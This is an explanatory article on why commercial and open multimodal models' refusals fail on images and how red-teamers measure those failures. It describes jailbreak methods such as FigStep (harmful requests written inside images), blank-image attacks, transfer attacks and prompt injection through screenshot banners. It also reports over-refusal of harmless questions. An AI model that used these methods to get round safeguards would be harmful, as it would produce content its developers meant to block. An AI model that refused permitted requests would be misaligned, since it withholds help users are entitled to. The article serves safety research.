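# Safety weaknesses of commercial multimodal AI models and the red-teaming that finds them

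## How commercial multimodal models are built, safeguarded and tested

A multimodal model is a large language model that takes in images, sound or video as well as text, and in some products generates them. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known commercial families. People use them to read charts, answer questions about photographs, hold spoken conversations and operate computer programs from screenshots. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety training, and add filters outside the models. Both are safeguards, a term for any measure against harmful output.

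A safeguard that blocks a typed request can fail when the same request arrives as a picture or a recording. Researchers and vendors look for such failures by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. To interpret their results, readers need to know how a picture reaches the language model, which safeguards were on during the test, and how the testers counted failures.

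### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, described a simple design made up of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Researchers still work with this design. For example, *ConvCue* (2026) starts from it and proposes an improvement to the encoder.

The image encoder is a neural network already trained on images. It turns an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which corresponds to a place in the image and may also carry information about its surroundings. The language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed-length vector for each one. It cannot use the encoder's vectors directly because they come from a different network and may differ in length from its own.

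The projector bridges the difference. In LLaVA it was a single matrix W, whose entries the model learned in training:

H = W · Z

Z stands for the encoder's vectors, and H for the new vectors, which have the same length as the language model's word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the projector as a small neural network instead of the single matrix, but its task is the same. The projector may also merge vectors, so that the language model receives fewer than the encoder produced. These visual tokens go before the user's question tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

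NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* follows one example through PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The image shows a red traffic light, and the question is whether to stop or go. The SigLIP encoder converts the image into vectors, which the system projects and joins to the question's tokens. The language model, Gemma 2, receives this combined input rather than the image itself and returns a single token, "stop".

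A typed word can therefore only select an entry from a fixed vocabulary, while small changes to an image's pixels can move a visual token almost anywhere in the model's embedding space. Even for ordinary pictures, the model's representations of an image and of a sentence with the same meaning may be some distance apart. This modality gap is one suspected reason why refusals learned from text do not always carry over to images.

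The scheme extends to sound and video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes an encoder for each kind of input, a fusion step that combines the results, and a decoder that generates the output. Fusion can be as simple as joining two lists, as LLaVA does, or it can let one kind of input influence how another is processed. Developers often reuse encoders from earlier projects, and Jain and colleagues point out that these encoders keep their old weaknesses, so noise that fools an ordinary image classifier can also fool an encoder of the same kind inside a multimodal model.

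LLaVA attached pictures to a language model that had already learned from text. A developer can instead train one model on several kinds of data from the start. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls Gemini 3 Pro "natively multimodal" and lists text, code, images, audio and video among the data for its first phase of training. A natively multimodal model may still have a separate image encoder, though some recent open designs drop it and feed patches of the raw image straight into the main network. The label also doesn't indicate how much of the later safety training used pictures or sound, and Google DeepMind gives no breakdown of that training by type of input.

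Vendors publish little else about how their models are built. The architecture entry for Gemini 3 Pro is one short paragraph. It describes a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, but does not explain how an image becomes tokens. In its section on data and training, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship, mentions diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning but does not describe the architecture.

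*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the middle group, which includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. The indicators and the set of companies changed between the two editions, so the low scores are more informative than the size of the drop. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. Companies tended to disclose that they had run safety evaluations, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Outsiders who want to know why a commercial model failed on an image mostly have to reason from open models and hope that the closed one works similarly.

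### The layers of safeguards

Safety training changes the model's parameters. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, in addition to filtering the training data. A model trained this way can refuse a harmful request without external safeguards, but only if it recognises the request as harmful in the form it receives.

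An input filter checks the request before the model handles it, and an output classifier, which is a separate model, checks the answer before or while the user receives it. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, together with human review. Other classifiers use the model's internal activations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added such classifiers for GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra, to detect abuse for cyberattacks.

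In the slowest layer, vendors search their records for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains a rare measurement of how such layers overlap. One check examines the prompt, and another examines both the input images and the generated image. OpenAI produced 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations, and an automated grader found that 685 of them breached policy. The prompt check flagged 529 of the violating images and the image check flagged 598. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27. By subtraction, both checks flagged 469 images, only the prompt check flagged 60, and only the image check flagged 129, so removing either check would have let through many more violations.

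An outside tester can see that a request was blocked but not which check blocked it. Text refusals are also hard to trace, since a polite refusal can come from the model's own training or from a stock message that the service substitutes for an answer. An answer that breaks off halfway suggests an output classifier, but testers can't count on such clues. Safeguards also change while the model keeps its name, and some depend on the account, so two people can get different replies to the same request. A tester who sends hundreds of attacks may eventually be treated as a higher-risk user and end up measuring safeguards that ordinary users never encounter.

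Vendors can test a product's safety layers separately. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the safeguards it uses in production, and warns that the tests measure only one layer. The resulting attack success rate may overstate how often an attack works on the product that customers use. Outsiders test the whole product as it stands that day, so a low success rate in their tests doesn't prove that the model would refuse by itself. Press reports often compare the two rates, although they measure different things.

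A model's safety on text and on images can also diverge. Google DeepMind tests the two separately with automated evaluations, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores changed by −10.4% on text and +3.1% on images compared with its predecessor's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card labels the same tests "lower is better". If that also applies to the earlier card, safety improved on text and worsened on images. Google DeepMind says human reviewers found nearly all the losses to be false alarms or not egregious, so the decline on images may be small, though a single overall safety score would have hidden it.

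### Who attacks, and with what access

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for the user, such as a web page, document or image, and the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. NVIDIA gives the example of an assistant that operates a computer from screenshots, where an advertiser who controls one banner on the screen may control enough of the image to inject instructions. A jailbreak usually ends in a forbidden answer, while an injection can end in an action, such as a payment or a transfer of data to the attacker, that might have been acceptable if the user had asked for it.

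Usage in the field is looser than this. OpenAI also uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the deploying company's instructions, and uses "indirect" only for the third-party case. Readers comparing prompt injection figures need to know which kind each vendor tested.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the attacker's aim. In white-box testing, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how to change each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely, so a computer can improve an attack step by step. NVIDIA did this with the traffic-light image until PaliGemma 2 answered "go". In black-box testing, the attacker has only inputs and outputs, as outside testers of GPT, Claude or Gemini normally do. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge, for example when a closed product contains an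 image encoder that anyone can download.

White-box attacks usually succeed more often, and Jain and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on a model's weakness. For a commercial product, that bound may be far above what an attacker can do in practice. Of the 65 studies they catalogue in detail, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mixture. Images or video are involved in 58 of the 65 studies and audio in only 9, so the small number of documented audio failures partly reflects how little researchers have studied audio.

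### Ways of red-teaming

Human experts try to break the model by hand, using what they know about the subject and about earlier failures. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used specialist teams from outside the group that developed the model. Human testers find unexpected weaknesses, but they are slow, and another team will not repeat their work exactly.

Fixed test sets make models easy to compare because every model gets the same harmful requests, but the sets go out of date. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum. Its current jailbreak set is biased against earlier GPT models because attackers built the prompts to defeat them, and OpenAI expects those models to score badly on it.

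An attacker can optimise an image using the gradients of an open model, which can be downloaded, and then try the image on a closed model. Success on the closed model is called transfer. In a 2023 experiment cited by Jain and colleagues, Dong and colleagues optimised images against open encoders and got wrong descriptions from Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini.

An attack by repeated querying doesn't require an open model. The attacker sends many variants of an input to the closed system and either uses the replies to choose the next ones or keeps whichever variant works. This takes many queries, which a vendor can notice.

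Language models can automate the search for weaknesses by writing attacks and changing their approach over several turns in response to the target's replies. OpenAI uses an automated attacker named GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist little beyond that attacker's usual methods, so OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak sets from an attacker it had not used in training.

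### Counting successes

The usual result of all these methods is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful requests ÷ all harmful requests in the test

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists attack success rate among the field's metrics, along with toxicity scores and the number of queries and amount of time an attack takes. The percentage means little without knowing how many tries each request had. Single-try scoring allows one, while best-of-k scoring allows k and counts the request as a success if at least one of them works.

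Suppose a tester has ten harmful requests and tries each five times, which makes fifty tries. On the first try, two of the requests obtain a harmful answer. Over all five tries, two requests succeed twice each, four succeed once each, and four never succeed. The tester can now report any of three figures:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First try only | 2 of 10 requests | 20% |
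| Every try counted separately | 8 of 50 tries | 16% |
| Best of five | 6 of 10 requests | 60% |

The model was the same in every row. If every try had the same independent chance p of working, the best-of-k rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% chance per try would grow to about 54% over fifteen tries. In practice, some requests fail every time and others succeed on the first try, so the rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts.

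The right figure depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The single-try rate roughly applies to someone with one chance, such as a person who plants an instruction on a page that an assistant will visit once, while best-of-k applies to a patient user who can retry.

OpenAI publishes both per-attempt and multi-attempt results for Astra. In its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks on average, so about 0.2% succeeded. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within fifteen attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over fifteen attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, much closer to the internal result. The two tests also used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain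 the whole gap between Astra's results.

In these calculations, a judge, either a person or a model, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. A lenient judge may count any reply that is not a refusal, while a strict one counts only replies that would help someone do harm. OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak tests in roughly the strict way. If a strict judge found nothing usable in two of the six successes in the invented example, the best-of-five rate would drop from 60% to 40%. Most large tests use a model as the judge because paying people to read thousands of answers would cost too much, but models also make mistakes. In its image test, OpenAI had its grader judge ten times and took the consensus, which reduces random errors but would not correct a consistent misreading of the policy.

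## Why refusals learned from text can fail on images

An attack success rate measures how often a safeguard fails but doesn't explain why. Researchers look for the cause in open vision-language models, because they can read the numbers each layer computes for the same request with and without a picture. Many of these models also contain a language model that learned to refuse harmful text before it learned to process images.

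The experiments suggest that adding a picture can change how the language model represents a request, so that the request no longer triggers the refusal learned from text. The effect was strong in small open models such as LLaVA-1.5. It is much weaker in newer open models when the harmful content is in the text, and adding a meaningless picture makes several commercial models refuse more often.

### The same request with and without a picture

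In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues use "safety alignment degradation" to mean that a vision-language model refuses fewer harmful requests than the language model inside it. They tested three open models that each join an image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Their main test set had 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture. The text contained the whole harmful request, so the model could answer without the picture.

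The researchers then replaced the picture with a blank image or a written caption, or left it out. They used Llama 3.1 8B, another open language model, to classify the answers. The unsafe rate is the percentage of answers classified as unsafe.

| Model | Original picture | Blank image | Caption only | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
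| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

All four columns of figures describe the same vision-language models and differ only in the input. A blank image contains no harmful content or hidden instruction, yet it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 1.91% to 56.87%. Something about the presence of an image must therefore have weakened the refusals.

The size of the effect depends on the requests and the judge. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports a similar test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 harmful instructions, where the attack success rate was 15% for text alone and 34% with a blank image. When the text already contained a jailbreak, the blank image raised the rate only from 42% to 46%. Liu and colleagues also found a smaller gap on 330 jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 12.73% without an image and 23.94% with a blank one. An image probably adds less when the wording alone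 already gets past many of the refusals.

### How an image can lower a refusal score

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. The last input token's activation is especially informative because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer, which often determines whether it will refuse.

Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a model with safety training, harmful and harmless text requests tend to occupy different regions. Subtracting the average harmless point from the average harmful one gives a direction r. The model's position along that direction can serve as a simple refusal score:

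score = r · h

Here h is the activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, and attaching an image lowers every score by 4.

| Request | Score for text alone | Score with image | Result with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely harmful | 10 | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmful | 8 | 4 | Answers |
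| Harmless | 1 | −3 | Answers |

The model now answers the request that scored 8, even though the wording is the same, but it still refuses the most harmful request. This is how a model can lose only part of its safety training.

An image also has to change the activation in useful ways for the model to be able to describe it. For example, an activation might have two entries, a refusal score and a number for the picture's content. The text request alone gives (8, 1), and the image adds (−4, 6), which makes it (4, 7). A correction that adds 4 to the first entry gives (8, 7), which restores the refusal and keeps the information about the picture.

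In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected harmful and harmless requests with related pictures, then made text copies by replacing each picture with a caption. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests by their activations.

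Probes trained on text correctly classified about 90% of other text requests in the middle layers, but only about 60% of requests with pictures. They classed about 95% of the harmless picture requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones, so most of their errors were harmful requests mistaken for safe ones, as in the invented example. Attack success rates were also higher for groups of harmful requests whose activations had moved further towards the "safe" side.

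When Zou and colleagues trained new probes to separate harmful from harmless picture requests, accuracy reached only about 65%. If pictures had moved every activation by the same amount, the new probes could have learned the new boundary and separated the requests as well as before. The pictures must therefore also have made the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap. In this dataset, a request's meaning could depend on its picture, so the models may sometimes have failed to recognise the harm.

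A single refusal score is also a simplification. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction from a language model's activations disables refusal and adding it induces refusal. But *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites later work that found several such directions. It also cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could encode a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

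A successful probe also doesn't prove that a layer controls refusal. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that changing activations along the safety direction in early layers of the image encoder strongly affected refusal. In some deeper layers, the same kind of change had little effect on the model's behaviour, even though safe and unsafe inputs remained easy to separate. Researchers therefore need to change activations and observe the model's answers, as well as measure where the activations lie.

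### Moving the representations back

Liu and colleagues made such an intervention. For each request they computed the difference between the activation for text alone and the activation for the same text with a meaningless image, and added it to the activation for the real input:

h* = h(text, picture) + α [h(text) − h(text, meaningless image)]

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 generally worked well. The method needs no further training but takes extra computation for every request. It reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on the original pictures from 61.53% to 3.15%, close to the rates for text alone. For ShareGPT4V, the rate fell from 57.09% to 1.46%. A version that used one average direction for the whole dataset needed less computation and reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate to 5.41%.

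The stronger correction lowered LLaVA-7B's scores by about two points on each of two tests of ordinary ability. At α = 2, the activations moved too far and the answers got worse. The model had evidently kept its ability to refuse, since the refusals returned without retraining.

The formula also limits what the result can prove. If the input image is itself the meaningless one and α is 1, the two image terms cancel and leave only h(text), the text-only activation, so a low unsafe rate for blank images is almost guaranteed. Real pictures are a better test, but the harm in these questions was entirely in the text, and the correction worked by restoring how the model processes that text.

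Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, retested the correction on other attacks with another version of LLaVA-7B. The average unsafe rate fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On FigStep, a test that puts the harmful request inside the picture as writing, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. That makes sense, because the text outside a FigStep picture is harmless, so there is no refusal to restore. However, the rate also fell only modestly, from 68.3% to 53.1%, on harmful prompts with matching web pictures. The fall to 3.15% therefore seems to depend partly on the test.

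### The layers where refusal starts

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) traced the failure to particular layers. They took 20,531 pictures of subjects such as weapons, blood and alcohol, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three open vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption.

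Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.90% of the captions about guns but only 5.72% of the gun pictures, which was the highest refusal rate for pictures across all categories and all three models. The task is mild, since a commercial vendor might well want its model to describe a photograph of a cigarette or a drink, but the models still responded very differently to a picture and its caption.

To find where a refusal begins, Xu and colleagues converted the activation at every layer into a probability for each possible next word. They then compared each layer j with the one before it:

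change = log [P(word at layer j) ÷ P(word at layer j − 1)]

The refusal starts at the first layer that boosts a word of apology more than any other word. At about the same layers, the last token attended most to the harmful words in the input. Blocking that attention in these layers reduced refusals of harmful text more than blocking it in other layers.

In the same layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were not very similar. Xu and colleagues then added the caption's average activation to each of the picture's tokens. The model refused harmful pictures more often, especially when they added it in the layers where refusal normally starts. The added activation also carried information from the caption, so the result shows that the refusal mechanism still works when it receives text-like information, but not that the picture's own tokens contained everything needed for a refusal.

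Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by training a model to give pictures and captions similar activations at every layer, without teaching it to refuse harmful pictures. Across the seven picture categories, the model refused between 9.48% and 30.83% of pictures, compared with 0.17% to 1.95% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. LLaVA-1.6 refused between 11.72% and 51.94% of the matching captions, so making the activations more similar closed part of the gap between pictures and captions.

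*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) describes a related failure in Qwen2-VL, a later open model. Signs of danger in the image tokens didn't reach the region associated with unsafe text in the language model, and they faded further from layer to layer. Strengthening these signs in just 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens was an effective defence.

### The modality gap and unsafe answers

The modality gap may arise before a model learns to hold conversations about pictures. Yang and colleagues measured it in five open models with a score that compares the image vectors and the text vectors at each layer k:

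gap = log [sum over all layers k of the distance between image vectors and text vectors]

The distance accounts for both the average position and the spread of each group of vectors. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.78 for the gap measured earlier, after the phase in which a LLaVA-type model trains only its projector. The early and late gaps had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the difference between models was already present after the first phase.

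With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neither correlation for unsafe answers does. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

Yang and colleagues therefore changed the gap directly. During the projector's training they added a penalty for distance between image and text vectors:

total loss = error in predicting the caption + c × average squared distance between image and text vectors

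The constant c keeps the penalty from dominating training. LLaVA-7B's average unsafe rate across several attacks fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model alone had an unsafe rate of 12.4% on text, so the method removed about 15% of the difference. The rate fell further for ShareGPT4V, from 39.5% to 30.6%, and for MiniGPT-4, from 54.4% to 30.1% on a smaller set of tests.

The results also varied with the attack. For LLaVA-7B, the unsafe rate on harmful prompts with matching web pictures dropped by 16.3 points, but on FigStep it fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%. These interventions provide stronger evidence than the correlations do that the gap contributes to unsafe answers, but they leave most of LLaVA's failures unexplained.

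### Rival explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed several other reasons why refusals fail. The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about simple tests.

| Explanation | Refusal of text alone | Harmful text with a blank image | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image shifts the representations | Stays strong | Weakens | Reversing the shift |
| Visual fine-tuning erodes refusal | Weakens | About as weak as text alone | Renewed safety training |
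| Safety data contain few images | Stays strong | May weaken | Safety training with images |
| Harmless parts combine into a harmful whole | Stays strong | Stays strong | Training on combined inputs |
| Understanding generalises further than refusal | Stays strong | Stays strong if the model reads the text normally | Safety training on each form the model understands |

Fine-tuning a language model on images can weaken the refusals it learned from text, even when the training data is harmless. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed unsafe text and pictures from a dataset, then used it to train Meta's language model LLaMA-2 Chat 7B to process images. The success rate of text-only attacks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

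Xu and colleagues found almost no such damage from visual training. LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.94% of the captions about guns, and the language model it was built on refused 52.46%. Zou and colleagues also dispute that visual training erodes a language model's safety, citing earlier studies in which it had little effect.

The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests. Erosion may therefore appear mainly when the wording makes a request hard to refuse. Erosion cannot explain the blank-image result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the same model with the same parameters refused nearly all the questions without an image.

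One reason refusals can fail on images is that the safety data contains too few of them. Lee and colleagues also gave another vision-language model, built on the open model Tulu-2, two kinds of extra safety training. Text-only safety data reduced the success rate of text attacks from 64.7% to 40.9%, but that of multimodal attacks only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Safety data with images reduced the multimodal rate to 14.0%. The two datasets differed in more than their images, so the images may not explain the whole gap, but this is the clearest evidence here that refusal training on text does little against attacks that use images.

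A low attack success rate can come from a model that refuses too much. The model with image safety data refused 42.0% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 14.4%. When Lee and colleagues gave the LLaMA-2 model its safety training after its visual training, multimodal attacks succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but the model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions.

A harmless sentence and a harmless picture can form a harmful request when combined. Each part alone might not trigger a refusal, so the model has to work out what they mean together. *VLM-GUARD* reports an attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 72% on 100 instructions that required both the image and the text, and 34% on harmful text with a blank image, though the two sets contained different requests.

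Adding a general reminder to behave responsibly cut the rate from 72% to 10%, but with blank images it fell only from 34% to 32%. LLaVA could apparently recognise many of the combined requests as harmful when the prompt included the reminder. The test didn't measure whether the reminder also made LLaVA refuse more harmless requests.

Lee and colleagues used SIUO, a benchmark in which an image and text that are each safe lead to an unsafe answer. After joint visual and safety training, the LLaMA-2 model had attack success rates of 0.4% and 0.0% on two other multimodal tests but 39.5% on SIUO. Safety examples with images had helped much less when the harm came from combining the image and text. Such combinations can't explain the blank-image failures, because a blank image adds no meaning to the text.

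Wei and colleagues used the term "mismatched generalization" in 2023 for cases in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. For example, a model may learn to understand pictures from its vast general training data, while its safety examples are written in ordinary sentences.

The results of Xu and colleagues fit this account well, since their models understood the harmful pictures enough to describe them but almost never refused. The results also fit a shift in representations. The two accounts are compatible because the first concerns what the model learned and the second concerns how a refusal fails to start inside it. Separating them requires measuring understanding and refusal on the same inputs, as later experiments with shuffled words and images on commercial models do.

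### Newer open models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, repeated the comparison on ten newer open models, including versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. The models have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and their developers present four of them as natively multimodal. Each of 472 harmful requests appeared in several forms, including text with no image, text with a blank image, and a neutral question about a harmful picture. GPT-4o judged whether the model refused. Averaging the published rates for the ten models gives the following:

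| Where the harm was | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| In the text, no image | 92.6% |
| In the text, blank image | 92.5% |
| In the text and in a picture | 90.9% |
| In an image, as written words | 87.5% |
| In an image, as a picture | 65.3% |

Adding a blank image changed each model's refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 90.7% to 85.2%, while Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 85.6% to 95.6%. The collapse seen in LLaVA-1.5 therefore does not occur in all vision-language models. But Li and colleagues chose requests that models usually refuse as text, leaving out borderline requests, where a small shift would matter more.

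Harmful pictures without harmful text remained a weakness. When these pictures came with a neutral question, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before it answers refused only 50.8%. Every model refused more often when the image contained harmful words, presumably because the model could read them and treat them like typed text.

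Li and colleagues then used probes to select individual neurons that might cause refusal. They set each one to its average value for safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. After silencing the confirmed neurons, they repeated the search to find any that had served as backups. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model that cause refusal of harmful text, but never more than nine for harmful images.

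Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of direct harmful questions by 43 points on average, whereas silencing the image neurons changed it by about one point. Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusal of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question by about 20 points. Much of the refusal of images therefore seems to depend on the mechanisms for refusing text, even in the natively multimodal models. The search covered only the language model, and most of the harmful pictures used to find image neurons came from one dataset, so it may have missed safety mechanisms elsewhere.

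### How far the findings carry to closed models

The blank-image test needs only black-box access. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it on four closed models in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. One set contained 100 harmless questions that sound risky, all about deception or harassment, and another contained 100 harmful questions from the same benchmark. The text of each question stayed identical across conditions, and every request in the image condition included the same white picture.

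| Model | Harmless questions refused, without → with image | Harmful questions answered, without → with image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Three of the models became more cautious, whereas LLaVA-1.5 became less so. On the invented score, an image that adds 4 points would move a harmless but risky-sounding question from 3 to 7 and cause a refusal. Plainly neutral requests would stay below the threshold. Consistent with this, three of the four models refused at most 2% of them with the image attached.

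The researchers also tested open models. A blank image raised the attack success rate of Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. Qwen3-VL-8B instead became more cautious, and its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound risky rose by about 30 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own computers without any outside filter, so the change must have come from the model. With the commercial products, an image might also activate a vendor's filter, and the test cannot separate the filter's effect from the model's.

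The models' refusals seemed to depend on details unrelated to risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. A blank image barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but the rate rose from 14% to 40% when a system message mentioned an attached file that was missing from the request.

These results support one part of the account for closed models, that an image can change a model's threshold for refusing even when the image is irrelevant to the request. The direction and size of the change can differ between models. In one family of open models, a blank image raised refusal of harmless questions by 8 points in the oldest generation, 1 point in the next and 28 in the newest. Since even results from a model's predecessor can't reliably predict its behaviour, LLaVA-7B's 61.53% shouldn't be used to estimate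 how often GPT, Claude or Gemini would fail. Also, none of the four closed models is a current flagship.

Zhang and colleagues used uninformative images, so their test doesn't show how closed models respond when the harmful content is in the image. Studies that compare matched image and text attacks on commercial models address that question. The idea that images shift the models' internal representations remains a hypothesis for these models, because only their vendors can read the activations needed to check it.

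## Written text inside images, from GPT-4V to today's models

The simplest way to put a harmful request in an image is to write it there. A model that can read signs, forms and book pages can also read a screenshot of a question. The typed part of the message can then be harmless, so a filter that checks only typed text won't detect the request. Any refusal has to come from the model itself or from a filter that also reads images.

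OpenAI described this problem when it first released a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Researchers have since measured it many times on commercial models. The attack success rates they report for GPT-4 range from 0.07% to 84.5%, partly because they used different attacks and counted successes differently.

### OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-4V

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is the first well-documented commercial case. OpenAI made GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with vision, widely available in September 2023. The company converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they would work as images. According to the card, developers can't use text-based rules to search for jailbreaks when the wording is inside an image, so they have to rely on the model's own visual ability.

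OpenAI ran these screenshot tests itself. The outside experts it invited found a related weakness. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures or groups when the user supplied a picture instead of a name.

OpenAI responded by changing both the model and the system around it. For safety training, it replaced the most harmful phrases in harmful text requests with pictures, so that the model had to combine the image and the text to recognise the harm. It also added an optical character recognition (OCR) tool to extract writing from images. A moderation system then scores the extracted text for harmful content, in addition to checking what the user typed.

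After the extra training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests to draw conclusions about a person that the picture could not support, such as what job she has. These figures don't measure resistance to writing in images, which OpenAI tested separately with screenshots of requests from its text refusal tests. On those, the model and the refusal system together reached the company's internal target of 100%.

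The 100% applies to the combined system and to requests in a form that OpenAI had prepared for. An attacker can change the form.

### FigStep and the task around the writing

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only black-box access and no optimisation. The attacker puts the harmful request in an image as plain writing, then types a harmless message asking the model to continue from what is in the image. If the model's refusals depend on harmful words appearing as typed text, it may read the request and carry it out.

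The researchers wrote 500 harmful questions on ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and tested six open models. They tried each question five times and counted a success if any answer broke the policy. People read all the answers, about 66,000 across the whole study. Typed questions succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% for FigStep.

The increase was larger for models that had refused more of the typed questions. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2, which had strict safety training, went from 23.8% to 82.6%, while a version built on Vicuna-13B went only from 83.4% to 85.2%. CogVLM rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting figure was misleading because it often misunderstood typed questions rather than refusing them, replying that the image contained no such information.

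Gong and colleagues then tested variations of the attack on three models, using 50 of the questions. The full attack succeeded 92%, 90% and 82% of the time. When they typed all of FigStep's wording instead of putting the request in the image, the rates were 60%, 30% and 0%. When they put the bare question in an image and asked the model to answer it, the attack worked at most 26% of the time. FigStep therefore depends on both the image and the task in the typed message, and a model can resist one layout but fail on another.

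The study also offers a partial explanation. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the final-layer activations for harmful and harmless typed questions formed separate groups, but those for FigStep inputs overlapped. Zou and colleagues found a similar overlap for requests with pictures. But in CogVLM the groups overlapped even for typed questions, so the pattern doesn't account for every failure.

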